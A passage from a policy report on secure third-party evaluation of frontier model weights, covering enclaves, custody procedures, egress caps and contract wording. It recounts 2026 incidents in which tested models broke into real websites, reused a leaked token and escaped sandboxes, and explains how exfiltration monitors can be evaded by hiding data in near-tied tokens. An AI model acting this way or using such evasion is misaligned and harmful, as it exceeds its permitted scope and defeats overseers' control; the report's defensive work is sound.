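The interface returns these signals but not the weights. A separate stage then checks and limits the data before they leave.

To probe the example model, a researcher could request the activations at one layer through the interface. The developer and the evaluator would only have to review the interface's code once, instead of approving new code for every experiment. That could save a lot of time, because probing usually involves trying many layers and many sets of prompts.

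The ICML paper describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production and the interface as a design that still needs to be built and tested. Pour Demain has tested part of the idea on GLM-5.1, a publicly downloadable model with about 744 billion weights. It ran the model on eight H200 accelerators in an enclave hosted by Tinfoil, a commercial enclave provider, and read the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test shows that existing tools can read the internals of a very large model inside an enclave. Because the weights were public, the test didn't put a developer's secrets at risk, and it doesn't show how well the interface would resist an evaluator trying to reconstruct the model.

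### Why the slowdown ranges from 5% to 38%

McCann-Sayles and Verma, writing for Tinfoil, put the slowdown in this test at 33–38%. Trask and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5% for their own framework, but for a different kind of work.

The figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100. Trask and colleagues cite it and report no measurement of their own on Gemini. The figure is the overhead the enclave hardware adds when the accelerator is working efficiently. McCann-Sayles and Verma give a similar range of 5–7% for ordinary use of a model.

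Pour Demain measured a less efficient setup. To generate one token, the main processor sends the accelerator hundreds of instructions. Software for serving models normally records this sequence once, then replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens copies out activations with small pieces of code that run between the layers, and a replayed recording skips that code. The tool therefore switches the recording off, and the processor sends each instruction separately again. In an enclave, encryption adds a small delay to each exchange between the two chips, so hundreds of exchanges add far more delay than one.

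McCann-Sayles and Verma run the same job in three ways to separate the two effects. The times in the table appear to come from a different model, and the last column gives the figures for GLM-5.1.

| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recording off, no vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
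| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The middle row shows that switching off the recording causes nearly all of the slowdown. The enclave adds about 0.05 seconds with the recording on and about 0.53 seconds with it off. Copying out the activations accounts for a few percentage points at most. A better version of the tool could switch off the recording only for the layers under study, but nobody has reported testing one.

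Even outside an enclave, the job takes 3.5 times as long with vllm-lens as in ordinary use, so an evaluator who probes a model has already accepted a much larger delay than the enclave adds. At GLM-5.1's rate, a probing run that takes ten hours outside an enclave would take a little over 13 hours inside. A six-week evaluation leaves enough time for this, and the evaluator can run its ordinary question sets with the recording on.

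The software that manages attestation and encrypted connections also adds processing time. *OpenPcc* (2026) measures this separately for an open-source system running Llama-3 8B, a small public model, on an H100. The software adds a single-digit percentage to the time the accelerator needs for each request, on top of any slowdown from the enclave hardware. A contract that sets a maximum slowdown should therefore specify the type of test and the baseline for comparison.

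### Models too large for one machine

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single accelerator with 80 GB of memory, so its weights probably take up less than a tenth as much space as the example model's. The GLM-5.1 test is closer to the example in scale. Its eight H200s have about 1.1 TB of memory in total, enough for the example's 800 GB of weights and the data it needs while running. At 2 bytes per weight, GLM-5.1 would take up almost 1.5 TB, so Pour Demain must have used a lower-precision version.

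*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, concludes that current enclave technology is typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up multiple terabytes. Models that large need several machines, and every link between the machines needs protection too. Even if the links are encrypted, the timing of their traffic may reveal something about the model's design, a risk that the 2024 trial identified for further research. Trask and colleagues list large clusters of enclaves as their next step. Until such clusters work, a developer of a multi-terabyte model could offer a compressed version, but the evaluator would then be testing a slightly different model from the one the public will use.

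### Lawyers and code reviewers

The human steps take longer than the computation. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. In the 2024 trial, approving one simple computation took nearly 27 minutes, even with everyone already on the same call and no real secrets in the code. If the evaluator in the example revised its tests 40 times and each revision needed a similar call, the calls alone would take about 18 hours. Reviewing a developer's proprietary code would take much longer, and the reviewers might be busy with other projects.

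The parties can do some of this work before the six weeks begin. They can agree on the enclave's software and the approved functions, use mock versions to find errors, and set a deadline for reviewing each change. They will also need people who understand the technology. ANSSI considers enclaves very difficult to use securely and finds few mature products that connect attestation to the release of keys. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure evaluation infrastructure that is possible and what developers and evaluators have put in place.

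### Attackers who can reach the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat the enclave protections of Intel and AMD processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could also use the stolen keys to compromise the protection on NVIDIA's accelerators. Two other attacks on enclaves, Battering RAM and WireTap, became public a few weeks earlier.

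A leaked attestation key is especially serious for an evaluation agreement. Anyone who obtains it can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. The developer's key service would check the signature, find the expected measurements and send the decryption key to a machine whose operator can read everything. Both sides would have followed the procedure correctly, and the logs would show nothing wrong.

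ANSSI had pointed out earlier that month that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. The agency concludes that enclaves are not secure enough against a hostile administrator making targeted, active attacks. It still recommends them as an additional layer of defence, preferably on dedicated hardware. Locked enclosures that detect tampering would make an attack harder to hide, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes early work on them.

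The same report discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics instead of a chip's signature to prove that a particular computation took place. They could show that the developer ran the agreed model. Producing them has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though researchers are making them faster. They would not replace the enclave here, because whoever runs the model and produces the proof still needs readable weights and questions.

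For now, where the hardware is located matters as much as which chip it uses. Physical attacks mainly threaten the evaluator's questions when the evaluation runs in the developer's data centre, and the weights when it runs on the evaluator's own hardware. A third party's data centre removes that conflict of interest, but both sides then have to trust its staff. The ICML paper offers three options for where to place the system, each distributing trust differently, so that developers with different concerns might still take part.

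A developer has more to lose from a leak than an evaluator does, because it cannot recall leaked weights, while the evaluator can write new questions with some effort. Developers of valuable models will therefore probably want the enclave in a building they control or at a cloud company they already trust. Evaluators who accept this should ask for an attestation service that the developer doesn't run, and for software they can rebuild themselves, which AVERI did not have in the Gemini pilot.

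## Placing a copy on the evaluator's own machines

An evaluator that holds the weights on its own machines can test the model without relying on the developer's computers or staff. This arrangement is the riskiest for the developer, because the security of the weights depends on an organisation it doesn't run. Encrypting the weights, restricting them to a short list of machines and keeping those machines on a closed network reduce the risk, but people at the evaluator can still reach the hardware.

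### When an evaluator has reason to hold the weights

The best reason to place a copy on the evaluator's own machines is classified testing. Government evaluators may be forbidden to send questions about nuclear weapons to a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to run on a system where those questions are allowed. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the American centre's parent agency, confirms that the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments. It doesn't specify whether the developers hand over weights. A developer could instead run the model for the evaluator in a data centre cleared for classified work.

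Having its own copy also makes an evaluator more independent. It can compare the file's hash with the released version's, use tools that the developer's security team hasn't approved, and keep the developer from seeing its questions. An enclave at a neutral cloud company offers much of this independence for a model that fits on one machine.

Some experiments are also too large or too long for borrowed computers. Steering the example model at each of its 126 layers, with ten strengths and 1,000 prompts, takes 1.26 million runs. Another researcher may want to repeat the work a year later, after the developer has retired the model. The developer could keep the file, record its hash and promise to supply it again, so the possibility of a repeat doesn't justify letting the evaluator store the weights for a year.

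However, a copy at a second site gives thieves another place to attack, one that the developer's security team can't watch directly. The stolen file might also be more dangerous than the public model. NIST notes that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and a thief who stole one would not need to remove its refusals.

### From security assessment to custody

Suppose the developer agrees to lend the evaluator a copy of the 800 GB file for six weeks. The table gives a workable sequence of steps based on the EU code of practice, developers' guidance and ordinary security practice. No published evaluation agreement is known to contain the whole sequence.

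| Step | What it prevents | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the evaluator's security | Delivery to a site that can't protect the file | Outside testers break in, or staff can't produce access logs |
| 2. Register the approved machines | Forgotten copies | A scan finds weights on an unlisted machine |
| 3. Deliver the file encrypted | Reading or altering it on the way | The file's hash doesn't match; simple theft may leave no sign |
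| 4. Release the key through two people or attestation | One person unlocking the weights alone | The key log shows a missing approval or an unplanned release |
| 5. Keep readable weights only in memory | Theft of a usable disk | The model starts after a reboot without a new key release |
| 6. Block general internet access | Remote theft, and attacks by the tested model | A test connection to an outside address succeeds |
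| 7. Monitor the machines | A slow or hidden theft | Staff miss a planned false alarm |
| 8. Name a custodian on each side | Delay while people work out who can decide | Nobody answers a practice call |

The assessment should cover the server that will hold the weights as well as the organisation. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an independent auditor examines METR's evaluation platform. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of security controls on a particular date, and for a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over several months. Neither would cover a server the evaluator bought afterwards. Tlaie and Farrell suggest that national authorities accredit evaluators, which could save each developer from repeating the basic checks.

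The register should separate places that may hold the encrypted file from places where readable weights may exist. In the example, the first group could include the shared storage and its backup, and the second only the server. Each entry needs a serial number, a location and the names of the administrators. Someone also has to scan for copies in places that people left off the register.

The developer encrypts the file before delivery and sends the key by another route. Sending the file by courier on a physical drive lets the evaluator keep the server off outside networks from the first day. It saves little time, since the file would transfer in under two hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second.

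The developer can split the 32-byte key *k* so that releasing it takes two people. It generates a random string *a* of the same length and calculates *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*, where ⊕ gives 1 at each bit where the strings differ and 0 elsewhere. The developer's custodian keeps *a*, the evaluator's custodian keeps *b*, and the server recovers the key as *a* ⊕ *b*. Neither custodian can learn anything about *k* from one share alone. Both have to take part after every restart, so the developer can block the next start by withholding its share.

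Controls on releasing the decryption key do not protect the weights afterwards. Once an ordinary server has the key in memory, an administrator can copy the key or the weights. Attestation can restrict the key to a secure enclave, but physical attacks remain a risk when the hardware is in the evaluator's own building.

Readable weights can still reach the disk from memory even when the original file is encrypted. Operating systems write memory to disk when they run short of memory, when a program crashes and when a machine hibernates, so administrators have to turn off all three functions. The evaluation software must also encrypt the rearranged weights and any fine-tuned versions before saving them.

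Monitoring has to catch a theft before the copying finishes. METR's published procedure escalates security alerts that remain unresolved for 12 hours. That may be soon enough for a suspicious login, but a thief with a gigabit connection could copy the example file six times in that period. A server that holds weights therefore needs to block unexpected transfers automatically, with a person investigating afterwards. The developer's custodian can receive records of logins, key releases and data volumes without seeing the evaluator's questions.

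Each custodian needs a deputy and the authority to shut the server down without asking a manager. In the AISI incident, the institute identified the unauthorised activity on 28 July 2026, and OpenAI (2026) reports that it learned of this on 3 August. A six-day delay would be far too long if a weights file were missing.

### The EU code as a baseline

The security measures in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) apply to developers that sign it, not to their evaluators. They cover a model's weights until the developer publishes or securely deletes them, so a signatory that sends weights to an evaluator should expect to remain responsible for protecting them. It can write the same measures into its agreement with the evaluator.

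Several of the steps above match the code closely. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires a secure registry of every device and location that stores the weights, and controls against copying them to unmanaged devices. It also requires protecting the weights in transport, at rest and in temporary storage, limiting physical access to the staff who need it, and regularly inspecting for unauthorised people or devices.

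The code's wording about copies is much better than a no-copy clause because it concerns *unauthorised* copying to *unmanaged* devices. An encrypted backup on a registered machine can comply, but even a single copy on a researcher's unmanaged laptop does not.

The code also requires developers to specify which attackers their security is meant to stop. The risk of placing a copy on the evaluator's server depends on the attacker, because a server that is well protected against a burglar could be nearly defenceless against an intelligence agency.

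### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, provides a scale for that choice in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each security level should stop most attacks by the corresponding type of attacker. The table gives RAND's rough descriptions of the resources for one operation, excluding equipment and skills the attacker already has.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
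|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or malicious insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable state agencies on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

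These are the attacker's costs, not the defender's. They may also be out of date. METR's attackers in 2026 used AI agents heavily to find weaknesses, so the same budget probably buys a stronger attack than it did in 2024.

The work RAND recommends grows quickly with each level of defence, though RAND does not give a simple price for each. Basic protection uses the ordinary practices of a well-run company. Defence against organised criminals and insiders adds strict limits on who can reach the weights, a programme for detecting dishonest staff, and break-in tests by skilled outsiders. The highest level needs fully isolated networks and specialised hardware, and RAND thought it would take years of development and help from national security agencies.

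One of RAND's most urgent recommendations was to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Sending a copy to an evaluator works against this by adding another system, which is a good reason to send it to only one evaluator and only one server.

Developers' staffing gives some idea of how much work it takes to protect model weights. In its 2025 report on the ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop most criminal groups but not the most sophisticated state attacks, Anthropic expects security work to occupy roughly 5–10% of employees. In spring 2026 it also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A non-profit with 100 employees could assign 10% of them to security, but it would then have only ten people to protect a file that would attract the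 same thieves.

### Could a small non-profit protect the weights?

METR is a useful test case because it has published both its safeguards and some of their failures. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) describes six confidentiality levels. Only researchers assigned to an evaluation can see a secret model's answers, and colleagues refer to the model by a codename. Staff must use phishing-resistant logins, most services accept only approved devices, and METR restricts which programs its computers can run. It runs security tests and audits at least once a year.

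These measures protect model access, conversations and test records. METR does not describe a system for storing a developer's weights, so its safeguards are only indirect evidence of how well it could store them.

In March 2026, a researcher put a METR access key on a personal cloud machine. An AI-written app on the machine had a flaw that silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the machine, got the key by asking an AI agent running there, and used it for three weeks to access public models at METR's expense. METR values the stolen usage at about $600,000 (*Update on Security at METR*, 2026). The researcher had no access to sensitive material, and METR found no compromise beyond that key.

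METR missed the theft partly because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing and produce many errors. The developer also wasn't charging for the usage, so METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft. An isolated weights server would be easier to monitor, because almost any large outgoing transfer would be abnormal.

In May, attackers looking for weaknesses in METR's public systems came close to finding a more serious one, a bug in a public website for reading test transcripts that could expose unpublished data. The website's database was supposed to contain only non-sensitive material, but it mistakenly included some records from sensitive models. METR believes the attackers never found the bug. After an independent researcher did, METR took the service offline.

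Both problems began outside the systems METR designed for its most sensitive work. A developer assessing an evaluator should therefore inspect the secure room and also look for credentials on personal machines and confidential data in ordinary databases. Since the incidents, METR has hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and planned to hire a full-time security engineer.

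Money is probably not METR's main obstacle to hosting a copy of the weights. Its August 2026 funding update reports about $71 million in commitments over six months, far more than a single secure server would cost. Smaller evaluators may lack comparable funding, and METR would still need time to recruit people and test its procedures.

A small organisation has the advantage that it could use a single isolated server with two or three administrators, while a developer has to protect weights that serve customers around the clock. With outside help, a well-funded non-profit could plausibly defend that server against ordinary criminals for six weeks. It would find a determined insider much harder to stop, and there is little reason to expect it to withstand a state agency. If such an agency would make the model a priority target, the evaluator should work on the developer's systems or at a government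 site built for that threat.

### The contract does not bind the model

The evaluator also has to contain the model. A contract can make the evaluator pay for damage, but the model is not a party to it, and the threat of liability does not constrain the model. Instructions in the prompt help, but they cannot physically stop the model from getting out.

Incidents at Irregular in 2026 show why an agreement to isolate a model is not enough. The evaluator's cyber tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error left one open, affecting tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In one test, the name of a fictional target matched a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the site, then found and used its credentials. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* quotes Anthropic's explanation of a "misunderstanding between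 us and our evaluation partner". Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, relays a similar account from Meta.

AISI had allowed internet access. It named the simulated networks its agents could attack but didn't explicitly tell them how they could use the open internet. OpenAI reports that its model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and made a server containing attack code reachable from outside. The attempt failed. AISI eventually noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. A gigabit connection could send out 450 GB in that hour, more than half the example file.

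None of these incidents involved stolen weights. A local copy would add that risk, because an agent that escaped its test environment might reach the server running it and send its own weights elsewhere. The evaluator should therefore run the agent's commands on a separate machine from the one that holds the weights. The two machines need to exchange only text, so the machine running the commands never needs permission to open the weights file.

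In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should go to the model's API, and the access keys should stay outside the sandbox.
- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
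- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Ideally, this happens inside a second sandbox.
- Check that each task has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.
- State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. Boundaries should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims that there is no connection.
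- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and stop any run that goes beyond its scope.

The wording of the prompt matters because Anthropic's models were told that their surroundings were simulated. When they found evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit that belief. An instruction not to go online still applies even if someone has left a connection open.

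Anthropic wrote these practices for models that evaluators reach through an API. With local weights, the evaluator can also remove the API connection, leaving no route to the outside. The evaluator should apply these practices to every test in which the model can run commands, because fine-tuning could remove the safeguards even in an evaluation unrelated to hacking. The evaluator could run the first escape test with a publicly available model, before the developer releases the key.

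Isolation should not depend only on software inside the server. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models once used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox. Unplugging the network cable or using a separate firewall to block all outgoing traffic adds another barrier. If a test needs the live internet, the evaluator can run it through the developer's API and keep the local copy offline.

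### The transfer to Los Alamos

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives and armed security brought the weights of o3, then a leading model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, installed them on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet.

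o3 was placed on Venado for research, not for an evaluation of the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says scientists from three national laboratories share Venado for work that includes studying how plutonium ages. Vox reports that they use the model much as other people use a chatbot. For this use, the server must read the weights, but the scientists have no reason to open the weights file themselves, inspect activations or train the model to stop refusing requests.

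Los Alamos also had secure buildings and long experience with classified computers before OpenAI arrived. A non-profit would have to build up much of this for a six-week test, while the laboratory could use it for years. After delivery, the laboratory first used o3 for a wide range of science, then moved Venado to a classified network for weapons research. An evaluation agreement should therefore require the developer's approval before the evaluator moves the weights to another network or uses them for another purpose.

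OpenAI's transfer to Los Alamos shows that a developer will release a physical copy of its weights when a powerful customer needs it and can guard it. The public accounts don't include the terms on copying, key release or deletion, so it's unclear what OpenAI required of Los Alamos, let alone what it would accept from an independent evaluator.

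## Limiting what leaves the controlled environment

Egress, meaning any data that leaves the controlled environment, is a better target for rules than copying. Copies of the weights do not harm the developer as long as they stay on the listed machines and only authorised people use them. The harm comes when a readable copy gets out. Egress is also easier to monitor, because a server constantly makes copies in ordinary operation, while its outgoing traffic passes through a few connections that staff can measure.

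Losing readable weights does the most damage. Derived material, such as recorded activations or a compressed version of the model, can also help a rival if enough of it leaks.

### How long a theft would take

A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry the example model's 800 GB file out in about 11 minutes, too fast for most security teams to notice and respond. If the developer caps outgoing data at 1 GB a day, the same transfer would take 800 days. At most 42 GB, or about 5% of the file, could leave during the six-week evaluation.

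A thief could compress the weights before moving them out. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the file to 200 GB. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could shrink the file by a factor of 16 to 100.

| Version | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 GB a day | Share that could leave in six weeks |
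|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 GB | 11 minutes | 800 days | 5% |
| 4 bits per weight | 200 GB | 2.7 minutes | 200 days | 21% |
| 16 times smaller | 50 GB | 40 seconds | 50 days | 84% |
| 100 times smaller | 8 GB | 6 seconds | 8 days | All of it |

The last two rows are uncertain for a model with 400 billion weights, because Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. But they found signs that larger models are easier to compress. To guard against the case in the last row, the developer would have to keep the six-week total below 8 GB, or about 190 MB a day.

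A cap also gives staff more time to catch a theft in progress. If they have a probability *p* of noticing it each day, a theft that takes *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 2% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs eight days escapes notice 85% of the time, compared with less than 2% for one who needs 200 days.

### What the cap costs the evaluator

A cap of 1 GB a day hardly affects an evaluator who only needs the model's answers. At about 4 bytes per token, 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each take up 200 MB, a fifth of one day's allowance.

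Activations take up far more space. Recording every layer of the example model produces about 4.1 MB per token, so 1 GB holds about 240 tokens, or roughly 180 words. The table shows what an evaluator might export from a probing experiment with 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each.

| Export | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 826 GB | 826 days |
| One layer, every token | 6.6 GB | 6.6 days |
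| Every layer, last token of each prompt | 4.1 GB | 4.1 days |
| One layer, last token of each prompt | 33 MB | Less than a day |
| A trained probe for each layer | 4.1 MB | Less than a day |
| One score per prompt | 4 KB | Less than a day |

The complete recording of the activations is larger than the weights file, so any export cap low enough to keep the weights in would also block the recording. The evaluator can instead analyse the activations inside the environment and export only the probes or the scores. This requires computing power and approved software inside the environment, and it suits planned tests better than open-ended exploration, in which researchers often want to return to the raw data.

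The evaluator could also export only a sample, such as one layer or the last token of each prompt, but might then miss the place where a warning sign appears. A quick search of every layer inside the environment would help it choose what to export. The parties can agree to allow an occasional larger file, such as the 4.1 GB export, after someone reviews it.

Limits that let evaluators study only the model's answers rule out the white-box tests that Apollo Research (2026) wants for models that detect when they are being tested. A small allowance for text and a separate one for internal data would be sensible.

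### Rate caps

In 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its weights (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The controls exploit the size of the weights, since a thief has to move far more data than most legitimate users do. When the system detects unusual traffic, it can block the transfer.

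Anthropic called the control experimental and gave no figure for the cap. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights before being detected. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls among its remaining tasks. An evaluator's large export would be one more exception, so it should have an expiry date and a named approver.

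Introducing the caps also improved Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because the company had to work out how data was flowing out of its internal systems. An evaluator hosting the weights would have to do the same work before choosing a sensible cap.

Later research by Anthropic staff and outside academics supports the basic idea. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB by any method. They also compressed chatbot text to about a tenth of its size, so a developer could set a much lower cap on outgoing text without cutting off legitimate users.

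A network cap doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive and carrying it out, so the host also has to disable the server's ports and control who enters the room.

### Automatic filters

A filter checks what is in an export. The simplest kind accepts only files in an agreed format, such as a table with one score per prompt. For text, a filter can look for long strings of numbers, or use a language model to measure how improbable the wording is. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) judge that both text filters take few resources to run but are easy to evade, because an attacker who controls the server can hide data in ordinary-looking sentences.

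Their stronger method reruns the model on a second, trusted server. A model picks each token partly at random, using a number called a seed, so the same prompt and seed should produce the same tokens. Differences may indicate data hidden in the answers. They estimate that this check could increase the time needed to steal a 1 TB model through ordinary answers from about one day to more than 200.

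Honest servers also produce some mismatches, because rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of harmless answers, depending on the model. An alarm triggered by every mismatch would therefore be useless, while one that checked each answer separately could miss a thief who leaks the weights slowly over many answers.

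The proposed monitor accumulates evidence across answers. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by 1 + λ(*A* − *q*). *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is an upper estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for suspicion, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If the traffic is harmless and resembles the traffic used to set up the monitor, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

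The monitor caught every simulated attack by a thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied, so the changes look like rounding errors. On one of the four models, the monitor failed to detect this attack in 250 answers, even though the thief was sending about 0.03 bits per token.

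At that rate, leaking even the 8 GB version of the example model would take about 2 trillion tokens. But leaking the 32-byte key that decrypts the file would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen ordinary answers. Anyone with the key and an encrypted backup could read the weights. The server should therefore erase the key from memory as soon as it has loaded the model.

### Human review

Human reviewers can judge whether an export makes sense for the evaluation, which a filter cannot do. Statistical research data centres have long checked results before releasing them.

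These centres let approved researchers analyse confidential records about people and businesses. Researchers can usually run whatever analysis they need inside, but they cannot take the records away, and trained staff check each table or chart before releasing it. A common rule of thumb is that every published figure should combine data from at least ten people or businesses.

Checkers also have to consider earlier releases. Suppose a researcher publishes the average salary of 11 employees, £40,000, and later the average for ten of them, £38,000. Each figure passes the rule of ten, but subtracting the two totals shows that the remaining employee earns £60,000. Exports from a model can also reveal more in combination than they do separately, so a reviewer needs to see all earlier exports.

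A reviewer can see that a cell in a statistical table contains only three people, but can't tell by looking whether a file of activations, which is a long list of numbers, includes weights. Reviewing the script that produced the file is more useful, as is rerunning it inside the environment and checking that the results match, allowing for small rounding differences.

Reviewing also takes time. If the evaluator submits two exports on each of its 30 business days and each takes half an hour to review, the reviewers need 30 hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that secure evaluation involves some trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency. The parties can reduce the delay by approving a script once and letting its later outputs through automatically, provided their size and format stay the same. They should also decide who reviews the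 exports, because a reviewer employed by the developer would see the evaluator's results before the evaluation was finished.

### Restricted interfaces and logs

An interface like the one Pour Demain designed for enclaves limits exports before anyone has to review them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* adds a "governed egress pipeline" to limit how much an evaluator could extract. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain has demonstrated the access controls in this design.

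Trask and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which the evaluator receives only aggregate metrics, such as the percentage of unsafe answers. This reveals very little about the model, but it would prevent evaluators from reading the answers and noticing something the metric missed. AVERI's staff did read the model's answers in the Gemini pilot.

Enough logits or activations can reveal a model's design, so a restricted interface needs to limit the number of requests as well as their type.

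Logs help the parties enforce these limits and investigate a suspected leak. Hurel and colleagues recommend keeping session logs and having the developer review query patterns. An evaluator that wants to keep its questions secret may object to that review. For most purposes, it is enough to log the account, time, destination, file size and hash of each export.

Logs are useful mainly alongside a cap on transfer speed that leaves someone enough time to act. At full speed, the 8 GB version of the example model would leave the environment in six seconds, long before anyone read the log entry.

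### What volume caps miss

Even a small daily export can be valuable to a rival, who could use the text for distillation. At about 4 bytes per token, 1 GB holds 250 million tokens, so the cap of 1 GB a day would allow more than 10 billion tokens over six weeks. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries for distillation.

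A separate allowance for text reduces the risk, but even the 50 million tokens in the earlier example could help train a model to imitate the original on a narrow subject. The developer can compare the queries with the agreed test plan and ask about any that seem unrelated. It has no technical way to prevent someone from training on answers that an evaluator legitimately took away, so it has to rely on the contract and on choosing trustworthy evaluators.

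Facts about the model's architecture can take up even less space. The example model's width and number of layers fit in a few bytes, and someone could memorize them. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights file can be highly sensitive. An interface could partly hide the width by mixing each list of 16,384 activations into a shorter list, such as 4,096 numbers, in a fixed way unknown to the evaluator. Many probes would probably still work, but researchers would need to check how much accuracy the probes lost.

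In a paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, a weaker model corrected some of its mistakes by asking a strong model ten yes-or-no questions, whose answers amount to 10 bits. Depending on the benchmark, the weaker model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and a stronger model could solve. Much of the gain came from asking the questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, the weaker model corrected 23% of its mistakes with the strong model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. Ten bits are therefore not a substitute for the strong model, but the result shows that an export's size in bytes is a poor measure of its usefulness.

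Caps on individual accounts also fail when people combine their allowances. If five researchers can each export 1 GB a day, together they can remove 210 GB in six weeks, which is more than the 4-bit version of the example model. The accounts could belong to different evaluators, or one evaluator could return for a second test and continue from where it stopped. The developer therefore needs a single running total for each model that covers all accounts, evaluators and earlier evaluations.

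## Writing clauses that replace the ban on copying

The evaluator should be able to obey every access-control clause, at least one party should be able to notice a breach, and both should know when the obligation ends. A ban on all copying meets none of these requirements, because loading the model copies the weights, neither party sees most of the copies, and the ban has no end date.

A clause that nobody can obey needs rewriting. One that the evaluator can obey but nobody can monitor may still be worth including as a promise, but the developer should not rely on it for security.

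The sample wording below is illustrative and not legal advice. It covers the hardest case, in which the evaluator runs an encrypted copy of the example model on its own server. If the developer hosts the model instead, it takes over the duties for machines and keys. Details that differ between evaluations, such as serial numbers and dates, go in a schedule, an appendix that the parties can update without renegotiating the whole agreement.

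### Machines, copies and people

> *Controlled environment.* The evaluator may hold weights only on the machines listed in the schedule, and readable weights only on machines that the schedule marks "readable". The evaluator may remove a machine at any time. The parties may add one only by written agreement.

If the clause lists, by serial number, the machines that may hold the weights, either side's custodian can compare the list with a scan of the evaluator's network. Drafters often write "secure systems" or "the evaluator's premises" instead, but nobody can check whether a system is "secure" in the abstract, and the premises include machines that should not hold the weights, such as the laptop at reception. The obligation ends for each machine once both custodians have confirmed that it no longer holds any weights.

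> *Permitted copies.* The evaluator may make copies of the weights by loading, running, storing or backing them up, provided that each copy stays in the controlled environment and the evaluator encrypts it whenever it is outside working memory. This clause overrides any earlier ban on copying that the parties agreed to.

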